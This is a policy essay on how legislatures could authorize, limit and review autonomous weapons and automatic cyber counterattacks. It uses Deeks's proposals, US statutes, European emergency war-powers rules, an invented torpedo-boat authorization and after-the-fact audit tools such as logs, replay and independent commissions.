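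A finding restrains automatic replies because it concerns a campaign of attacks, and a single burst of malicious traffic cannot show that attacks are systematic or ongoing. To make it, officials have to compare many incidents and decide which government was behind them. An automatic counterattack system like MonsterMind could not make that judgement in the time it had to respond.

However, the text does not require a new finding for each operation, and findings do not expire. A president could determine in January that Russia is conducting a campaign and let Cyber Command automate its replies for the rest of the year. A person or a system would still have to attribute each attack, because the permission covers only action against that campaign. Deeks concludes that the government would have difficulty relying on section 1642 for an automatic system unless the system responded only to attacks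 with signatures from the four named states, meaning recognisable patterns such as code or servers that a group has used before.

Attackers can copy signatures, and Deeks warns that a list of named states may encourage them to. A fifth state that wanted the United States and Iran to fight could rent servers in Iran, reuse code from a known Iranian operation, and attack an American port. A human analyst might wonder why Iran had chosen that port, but software that checked only the signature would hit back at Iran. The fifth state could have learned from the statute which countries were worth impersonating. If the president had already made a finding about Iran, the forged attack would look like part of the same campaign. The 2022 law removes the list, but the problem remains because a forger can now impersonate any government.

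A legislature could also require a minimum level of confidence about the source of an attack before the military strikes back. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that one defence bill could have imposed such a requirement. According to an unnamed official, members of the National Security Council thought the bill would cut into the president's authority to launch operations independently. Even with a minimum, software could assign 95 percent confidence to a false attribution if a forger had supplied all the evidence it analysed. Requiring some evidence that the attacker does not control, such as intercepted communications, would help, but gathering it usually takes people and time.

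### Emergency rules in Germany, France and Sweden

Some democracies let the government act first in an emergency and involve parliament later. Germany normally requires its parliament, the Bundestag, to approve armed operations abroad in advance. Section 5 of the Parliamentary Participation Act makes an exception for imminent danger that allows no delay, and for rescues that a public debate would endanger. The government must then ask for approval without delay, and must end the operation if the Bundestag refuses. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, advises that "imminent danger" should be read narrowly. In another paper, the service writes that parliament can still consider such operations later and has a right to recall the forces.

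A legislature's right to recall forces is useless once the operation is over. In a 2015 case about an evacuation from Libya, Germany's Constitutional Court held that the government does not have to seek a vote if an operation ends before the Bundestag can first deal with it, though it must promptly give parliament a proper account. The court also held that judges may fully review whether the emergency was real. A bill before the Bundestag in 2016 would have added the duty to report on finished operations to section 5, but in 2018 the research service was still quoting the section without that addition. An exchange of fire between machines could be over in seconds, in which case the Bundestag would get a report but no vote.

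In France, according to Deeks, the government must notify the National Assembly within three days of intervening abroad. Members may then debate the intervention without a vote, but the government needs their authorization to continue it beyond four months. The month of drone warfare that Admiral Paparo described in the Taiwan Strait would end well before that vote.

Sweden's government can send forces abroad only under a law that sets out the grounds. It does not need parliament's permission to respond to an armed attack on Sweden or to prevent a violation of Swedish territory. Software could apply the territorial part of this rule fairly easily, because a vessel can detect whether another ship has crossed a border. But ships sometimes cross by mistake, so a crossing alone would be a poor reason to fire.

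Deeks described the French and Swedish rules as they stood in 2020, so a legislature copying them should check for later changes. Sweden has since joined NATO and promised to help defend its allies, but its exception for Swedish territory does not cover attacks on them. Deeks also notes that where a constitution requires prior approval, the requirement may apply only to sending troops. Neither a cyber counterattack nor an uncrewed vessel puts troops abroad, so the requirement might not cover them. The useful time to vote on such systems is before they are activated.

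### Deeks's proposed limits

Deeks thinks legislatures should first decide whether to accept highly autonomous cyber tools. Those that do should define the settings in which the armed forces may use the tools, name the adversaries, and specify which foreseeable effects they will tolerate. They should also require compliance with international law and hard stops on escalation. She adds that they might require the software's decisions to be explainable and its effects to be reversible.

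A cyber operation can have reversible effects if, for example, it locks a server instead of wiping it. Sinking a ship is irreversible, so for armed vessels the nearest substitute is a limit on what they may hit and how much. Deeks also cites a proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, to separate AI systems from one another. In the border scenario with the two robots, a robot's report of an attack would then be unable to set off an artillery battery by itself.

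She would have several agencies write the rules of engagement for autonomous cyber systems, so that diplomats and civilian lawyers, as well as officers, have a say. The same arrangement could have helped at the reef. A foreign ministry official who read the rule "return fire" might have asked what the vessel would do about a warning shot.

Several agencies can also take a long time to agree. During the Obama administration, officials argued for weeks about whether to tell other countries that the United States planned to sabotage Islamic State computer services hosted on their territory. The first Trump administration apparently gave commanders more freedom, but its policies were secret, so Deeks could not tell whether the results were better. Delay matters less for rules that officials write before deployment, because they have time to settle disagreements before a vessel has to act within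 seconds.

### A model authorization for a strait

Suppose a democracy has promised to defend an island 90 nautical miles from a hostile neighbour, and keeps 40 uncrewed torpedo boats nearby. Its legislature authorizes force against an invasion of the island by that neighbour, and lets the boats' software open fire only under the conditions in the table. The country and all the numbers are invented.

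| Clause | Number | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Area | 10 to 40 miles | Software may fire only in a zone between these distances from the island's coast |
| 2. Trigger | 20 ships in one hour | The president has found in writing that the neighbour is invading, and this many ships, each over 100 metres long and heading for the island, have entered the zone |
| 3. Target types | One type | Ships over 100 metres long that are heading for the island. No smaller boats, aircraft or targets on land |
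| 4. Ceiling on effects | Four ships, then 40 | Until an officer confirms the invasion, only four boats may fire, at one ship each. After that, the boats may attack up to 40 ships in all |
| 5. Pause for human confirmation | Ten minutes | Each of the four boats alerts an officer and waits this long. It may then fire once unless the officer forbids it. No boat may fire again until an officer confirms the invasion |
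| 6. Expiry | 12 hours and one year | The permission to fire lapses 12 hours after the president activates the boats. The law lapses after a year |
| 7. Renewal | Seven days | The president may renew the 12-hour permission for up to a week in total. To go beyond that, or to extend the law, both houses must vote |

The threshold of 20 ships is based on the assumption that the busiest hour on record brought six large ships towards the island. The first ceiling applies to each boat because a boat can count its own shots without a radio, whereas a ceiling for the whole fleet would require the boats to exchange data on what they had hit. The week in clause 7 is more than twice the three days that Congress took to authorize force in September 2001.

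Clause 5 treats an officer's silence as consent the first time and as refusal after that. If silence always meant refusal, the neighbour could disable the boats completely by jamming their links, but if it always meant consent, a broken radio could lead to the sinking of 40 ships.

The conditions apply only to software. Officers could still order a boat to fire under the president's ordinary orders and the rules of engagement, if they could contact it. The navy would have to switch off any separate self-defence software, or a boat could repeat the reef incident without meeting any of the conditions.

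#### A false alarm

The neighbour holds an exercise in which 25 landing ships sail towards the island. If the president makes no finding, no boat can fire by itself. If he makes a finding by mistake, the ships are safe as long as they turn back before they reach the zone. If they enter the zone, an officer has ten minutes to forbid the first shots.

The boats would therefore sink ships by mistake only if the president's finding was wrong, the ships entered the zone, and no officer could reach the boats in time. If the chance of a mistaken finding is 5 percent a year, the ships then enter the zone one time in ten, and the links fail one time in five, the combined chance is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. But a navy rehearsing an invasion may well rehearse jamming too. If the links always failed during such exercises, the accident would happen once in 200 years. With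 300 people on each ship, the four shots could kill 1,200. The ceiling would prevent more deaths in the accident itself, but it might not prevent a war afterward.

#### A real attack

This time 40 landing ships leave the neighbour's coast at 15 knots. They take three hours and 20 minutes to reach the zone, during which the president can make the finding and activate the boats. Crossing the zone takes another two hours. If 20 ships have entered after half an hour and the boats then wait ten minutes, the leading ships are ten miles into the zone when the boats fire the first torpedoes. If an officer confirms the invasion at that point, the whole fleet of boats has 80 minutes to attack the leading ships before they leave the zone.

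If the neighbour has jammed every link, the boats can hit at most four ships, and at least 36 of the 40 get through. Defenders of pre-delegation would reasonably say that this is hardly a defence. The legislature could raise the first ceiling from four ships to 20, so that the boats might stop half the fleet without any contact. But that would also put up to 6,000 people at risk in a false alarm. The legislature might do better to keep the low ceiling and pay for officers on the island, close enough to the boats to get a message through.

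#### An adversary who has read the law

The neighbour could send 19 ships, then another 19 just over an hour later, and all 38 would cross without triggering an automatic shot. It could also use landing craft shorter than 100 metres, or threaten an invasion for a week until the president had used up his renewals. More cynically, it could send 20 old freighters with civilians aboard and film the automatic weapons firing on them.

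As a partial remedy, the law could state only a range, such as 10 to 30 ships, and leave the exact threshold to a classified annex. The neighbour could then no longer rely on 19 ships being safe. Its other tricks would still work to some extent, but only against the automatic fire. To land safely, it would also have to stop officers from ordering the boats to attack, so jamming would remain its best option.

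### Objections to deciding in advance

Critics could call such a law a blank cheque, because the legislature would be voting for a war that might begin months later. *Delegating War Powers* argues that how Congress authorizes war matters as much as whether it does. By that standard, the model law compares well with the open-ended Iraq law of 2002, because it names one enemy and limits where, when and how much software may shoot. But the president still makes the finding and could do so on thin evidence. Legislators might also loosen the limits later, perhaps allowing four first shots one year and 20 the next. Congress loosened limits in this way when it went from four named states in 2018 to any foreign power in 2022.

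Another objection is that a public law ends useful ambiguity, which was also a problem with the failed bills to authorize the defence of Taiwan. The neighbour would learn that a large landing meant war, and might conclude that a blockade did not. On the other side, Deeks quotes the constitutional scholar Tom Ginsburg, who argues that when a public debate ends in a decision to fight, the adversary has better reason to believe that the country is committed, and may back down. That is a good argument for clarity about an invasion, where the country does intend to fight. For lesser threats the legislature could leave the response open, although an adversary might still read silence as permission.

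Triggers also become obsolete. If the neighbour built a fleet of small uncrewed landing craft, the 100-metre rule would exempt them from attack. Technology has already overtaken the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which by Deeks's account clearly would not apply to most cyber operations. A one-year expiry makes legislators review the numbers, but an authorization attached to an annual defence act could lapse because of a dispute about something else, like the one that stalled the US act for fiscal 2027. A separate vote on a fixed date would be safer.

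Secrecy is a harder problem. If the threshold is in a classified annex, most members will vote on a range without knowing the number. Even a legislature's specialists may not get to see such settings. Deeks recounts that Congress struggled for months to see a classified presidential policy on how officials approve offensive cyber operations. Officials may also misunderstand their own systems. In 2013 the US director of national intelligence disclosed that parts of the National Security Agency had lacked a shared understanding of a system for collecting phone records, and so had unintentionally misdescribed it to the court that supervised it.

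A US law of December 2019 offers a partial precedent for disclosure. The defense secretary must notify the armed services committees within 15 days when the president delegates certain powers over cyber operations to him. Within 15 days of approving a plan under those powers, he must also tell them its objectives and the countries where it may apply. A legislature could require the same disclosures for the boats before activation, along with the exact threshold and the test results.

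Deeks suggests that legislators ask to watch the armed forces test autonomous systems, and that they appoint independent experts with security clearances to review the systems. Committee members could also try the exercise proposed earlier for presidents, predicting from 100 recorded encounters when the boats would fire. Members who could not do this would have good reason to vote no. Reports after an operation could show whether the settings had worked as officials described. The navy should have to notify the committees before any software update that changes when the boats fire. Otherwise, the committees might approve one version and the navy might deploy another.

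## How could a legislature review such force afterwards?

A legislature that has set conditions for automatic fire has to find out whether the armed forces kept to them. Deeks expects this to be difficult even for the US Congress, which has large, specialised committees. Legislators may not know that a system exists, because the laws that fund weapons do not always describe them in detail. A committee could pay for patrol boats without learning that they can fire by themselves. Members who know about a system may not understand the technology well enough to ask useful questions. Deeks cites a 2016 Senate proposal on encryption that critics attacked partly for getting the technology wrong. Smaller legislatures have even less help; in 2004 the defence committee of Hungary's parliament had a budget of €4,000.

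Governments also have no time to consult legislators about a particular exchange, and investigators may struggle to work out afterwards what happened. Deeks thinks it is easier to review radar patterns, or trace a mine found on an oil tanker, than to recreate a cyber exchange and explain it to a committee. Journalists covering a cyber exchange have no battlefield to visit or troops to interview. The vessel at the reef would leave more evidence, including a damaged cutter and surviving witnesses, but there would be no crew to question.

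Deeks notes that legislators have more freedom to condemn a use of force that ended quickly or involved few troops abroad. A clash started by an uncrewed vessel may be both brief and involve few troops, so a member who criticises it is less likely to be accused of abandoning soldiers in the field.

### What the Pentagon must report about cyber operations

Congress already has a reporting system for secret operations that might provoke another country. Under section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the defense secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". This means an operation that the armed forces carry out to affect a foreign country or terrorist group with which the United States is not openly fighting. Officials must also have rated at least one of its risks, such as collateral damage, political retaliation or unwanted detection,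 as medium or high. The secretary may report other operations. The requirement does not cover covert action or exercises to which every affected country has agreed.

The notice goes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. Deeks proposes also sending reports on operations under the 2018 cyber authorization to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees, whose members are more likely to ask how another government will react.

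Section 484 of the U.S. Code also requires senior officials to brief the defence committees four times a year on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations, including clandestine ones. Officials from the Pentagon's policy office, Cyber Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the briefings, which must cover legal issues and any new presidential directives or delegations of authority.

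These rules partly replace older ones. Chesney explains in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* that in 2018 Congress exempted secret military cyber operations from the law on covert action. That law requires the president to approve each programme in writing and inform the intelligence committees.

Section 395 does not suit automatic replies well. Most of the risk ratings are made during planning, and the rating for political retaliation comes from an assessment in the operation's plan. A system that replies to thousands of attacks might have only one plan. If officials rated the risk of retaliation as low when they switched the system on, a reply that enraged a foreign government might not need a report unless it also caused serious collateral effects. A reply that hit a hospital server in a third country might also go unreported, because nobody intended to affect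 that country. Congress could close both gaps by requiring a report whenever software acts outside American networks without a person's approval.

Other operations fall outside section 395 altogether. Ali argues in *The Bloody Nose* (2019) that section 395 does not change the oversight of certain cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which vetted companies will carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. According to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies To Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*, two officials, from the justice and homeland security departments, must approve each operation in writing. Those approvals would not go to Congress under section 395, because it covers only the armed forces.

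The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* sets the same 48-hour notification limit for physical force. Chesney traces that rule to concern about killings and captures away from recognised war zones, so the rule would probably cover the deaths at the reef.

Little is publicly known about how well the Pentagon complies. In 2020 Chesney wrote that researchers would need extensive interviews with the people involved to judge how well the cyber rules work, and Deeks was unsure whether Congress was getting the information it needed. Others think there is already too much paperwork. Zehtab, an American officer, calls the system highly bureaucratic and says it distracts from missions without ensuring that they are legal.

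### The fight over a presidential memorandum

Legislators will struggle to judge a report on a single operation without knowing the rules that governed it. In 2018 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which sets out how officials approve cyber operations abroad. It replaced an Obama-era process that had required the president's approval for operations outside American networks. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the administration gave the defense secretary more authority over military cyber operations that year.

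The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, from both parties, had the clearances to read the memorandum and asked for it in letters and at hearings. The White House told Roll Call that it kept Congress "appropriately informed". Mac Thornberry, the committee's senior Republican, said the Obama administration had shared its version and that the White House counsel had eventually agreed to do the same. But the committee still did not get the document.

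Congress then wrote its demand for the cyber memorandum into the defence act that Trump signed on 20 December 2019. A House aide told the Washington Examiner that this would end any claim that no law required disclosure (*Trump signs bill easing congressional oversight of cyber policy*). The act gave the White House 30 days to comply. Committee members first read the memorandum in March 2020, about seven weeks after the deadline, according to C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020).

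Jim Langevin, the Democrat who had led the effort, said he was now more confident that the necessary checks existed. He was also "deeply disappointed" that disclosure had taken more than 17 months, and he wanted better measures of success than the number of operations. His reaction suggests that the secret policy was not reckless. But the armed forces had worked under the new rules for well over a year before their overseers could read them, long enough for an uncrewed fleet to complete several patrols. The White House could miss the statutory deadline because the act set no immediate penalty for doing so.

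### What a report two days later can do

Suppose the exchange at the reef on Tuesday night lasted four minutes. Under a 48-hour rule, the navy would not have to tell Congress until Thursday night, by which time the lieutenant's 72-hour permission would have expired or be about to. Because the radio link was down, the navy might first learn of the deaths from the foreign government.

Such a report cannot stop the first exchange or a quick reply to it, but it can help prevent later ones. The fleet in the earlier example wrongly fires in one encounter out of 10,000 and has 100 encounters in 48 hours. If errors are independent, the chance of a second wrongful shot is about 1 percent before the report arrives and 84 percent over the following year if nobody changes anything. A report would be much less useful in the other version of that example, in which a rare kind of radar interference makes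 the fleet fire on about five ships within hours.

Commanders can recall their vessels without prompting from Congress, and after four deaths they probably would. The report matters most if they keep the vessels in use. Committee members could then ask why the navy was about to activate the same software again, and whether other vessels still had the rule that let this one respond to a warning shot. They could also tell the navy to preserve its records before a routine update or repair destroyed them. Without those records, nobody could fairly decide whether to blame the lieutenant, the fleet commander, the ministry or the manufacturer.

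### The evidence a reviewer would need

The most useful record is a log of what the sensors detected and what the software did with it. At the reef, a good log would show that the microphones picked up gunfire, that nothing hit the vessel, and that the "return fire" rule did not require a hit. Machine records can also correct people's memories, as when the Aegis recordings showed that Iran Air Flight 655 had been climbing.

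A log can fail because the vessel sinks, or because engineers did not store the right data. The Pentagon's Tutelage system inspects about 260 billion packets of data a day, so somebody has to choose in advance what to keep. The navy could also alter a log that embarrassed it. To make edits detectable, engineers can compute a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if the entry does, and send the codes to an outside body. That body could then check whether anyone had changed the data later, but not whether the sensor was right.

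Investigators also need an exact copy of the software and settings that were in use when the vessel fired. If technicians install an update when it returns to port, they may erase that version. If the model keeps learning at sea, the version in use may have existed for only a few minutes. The navy could require such a model to save a copy of itself before every engagement, or forbid learning on patrol. The navy's contracts should also give investigators access to any part of the software that the supplier controls.

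With the log and the right version of the software, engineers can replay the incident. They feed in the recorded sensor data to see whether the software fires again, then change one detail at a time, such as moving the cutter's shots further from the vessel or removing the sound of gunfire. If the software follows a fixed rule, this quickly shows which condition caused the shot.

Replay is less conclusive for a learned model. Suppose engineers make 1,000 slightly altered copies of the cutter's approach, and the model fires in 430 of them. They would learn that small changes in the approach could easily have reversed the decision, but not which features of the approach had affected it. Military Times reported that the military ethicist Joseph Chapa told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in input can substantially change what statistical systems do, and that the more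 complex ones are hard to audit afterwards. Replay also covers only one side. If the Russian robot in the border scenario had waited a second longer, the Estonian robot might have acted differently, and Russian engineers could not simulate that without the Estonian software.

Reviewers could rerun an autonomous system's decision 1,000 times, which they can't do with a human captain's. Deeks suggests that transparent algorithms might be easier to audit than people, which is a good reason for a legislature to insist on fixed rules or interpretable models.

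A separate register should record who set each limit, when, and on what evidence. At the reef, it would list the ministry's approval of the software two years earlier, the fleet commander's patrol order, and the lieutenant's choice of area and duration. This would make it harder to blame only the most junior person. The register should also include changes made by contractors, such as the technician who extended the Taiwanese gun's radar range on the day it shot down a Learjet.

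The register would fail if people signed without understanding what they were approving. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said at the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She was talking about officers who approve strikes, but the same is true of an official who approves a threshold. The register should therefore include the test results that each person saw before signing.

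### An independent commission

If legislators doubt they can assess such evidence themselves, Deeks suggests a commission of independent experts with security clearances. It would report regularly to the legislature and, in unclassified form, to the public. She models it on the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, which both oversee surveillance. For weapons, the commission would need engineers who could run a replay and people who know how navies behave around one another.

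The Pentagon has a stake in the outcome of investigations into its own weapons. After the missile strike on the Iranian school in February 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether artificial intelligence had helped choose the target. American military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon had still not released their findings by the September hearing. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the hearing that information about military AI had often come from reporters and whistleblowers rather than the government.

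The executive branch can also obstruct a commission, because it grants clearances and holds the logs, and can refuse or delay access. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. Congress could make a weapons commission part of the legislative branch, like its own auditors, so that a president could not dismiss the members. The president could still withhold documents, and the commission's public reports might leave out the thresholds that mattered most.

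### Reviewing the settings before anyone fires

All these tools work better when used before a weapon has killed someone. The example fleet has 18,250 encounters a year, far more than any committee could examine, but it might use only a few software versions and sets of limits. A mistake in one setting affects every encounter where that setting applies, so a committee's time is better spent reviewing settings than individual shots.

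The navy could also run the software on patrol with the guns disconnected and record each time it would have fired. Reviewers could then replay each wrongful "shot" without anyone having been killed. If ships needed protection, the navy could keep the guns connected for incoming missiles from the start. A year without a wrongful shot would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the example fleet has about a 16 percent chance of such a year.

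The rules on cyber weapons provide some precedent. Section 396 of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees the combined results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons every quarter, and to notify them within 48 hours of using one. The committees can therefore learn of a legal problem before anyone uses the weapon. But combined results may make it hard to spot a problem with a single system, and a legal review does not show whether the settings are wise. For an armed vessel, the committees would need separate results for each version of the software.

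For cyber operations, Deeks recommends asking where operators have already gained access to foreign networks. They may have gained it only to gather intelligence, but they could also use it for an attack. A committee that knew about this access could ask what an automatic system might do with it. The equivalent question at sea is where the navy has stationed its armed boats.

Members who approved the settings in an early review may be reluctant to criticise them after an accident, because they would share the blame. A commission that had no part in the approval could investigate more freely. Early review also creates more secret documents that someone could leak. *Will Congress finally see withheld cyber documents?* (Pomerleau, 2019) includes advice that Congress must prove it can be careful with such information.

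### Suspensions, votes and money

A legislature could decide in advance what happens when software fires at people outside a war the legislature has authorized. The quickest consequence would be automatic suspension: every weapon with the same software and settings would lose permission to fire by itself at crewed ships and aircraft. The weapons would regain permission only after investigators had found the cause and testers had checked the repair. They could still defend against missiles in the meantime.

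The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why the suspension should not wait for a full explanation. In October 2018 an automatic flight-control program contributed to a crash in Indonesia that killed 189 people. Regulators let the model keep flying, and less than five months later the same program contributed to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157.

The navy could not send a suspension order to a vessel without a radio link, so each vessel would need to switch off its own automatic fire after its first engagement with a crewed craft. This would also limit the damage if a shared fault appeared across the fleet on one day, because each vessel could make the mistake only once. A rival might exploit the rule by provoking one vessel into firing, then attacking while the rest were suspended. Officers could still order suspended vessels to fire, but only those they could contact.

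The law could let the president lift the suspension for a week by certifying that an attack was under way, but it should probably not let him renew the exception alone. War on the Rocks reported that Trump issued a waiver in Moscow's favour soon after Congress passed a Russia sanctions law in September 2026.

A required vote is slower but harder to avoid, depending on what happens if Congress does nothing. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule an executive action without passing a law, which the president can veto. If the weapons stayed active until Congress voted to stop them, opponents would usually need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. If the weapons stayed suspended until Congress voted to restore them, the president would need a majority in each house. Suspension by default is safer in peacetime, but a deadlocked Congress could keep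 a repaired weapon out of use for months. Requiring both houses to vote within, say, ten days of receiving the investigators' report would reduce that risk.

Congress can also withhold money until it gets an answer. After four American soldiers died in an ambush in Niger in 2017, Congress held back certain funds until the Pentagon reported on the awards and disciplinary action that followed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FY2020 NDAA Reports or Studies*. For an autonomous weapon, Congress could withhold funds until the commission received the logs and the software version. A threat to stop paying for the whole fleet would be less believable, because members who think the country needs the boats would hesitate to carry it out.

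The dispute over NSPM-13 suggests a simpler condition for the next patrol. The law could permit automatic fire only after the committees have received the settings and test results, and end that permission if a 48-hour report does not arrive. If the White House delayed the documents, it would also delay its own deployment. A president could still ignore the law, but only by ordering officers to activate weapons that Congress had told them to leave off.
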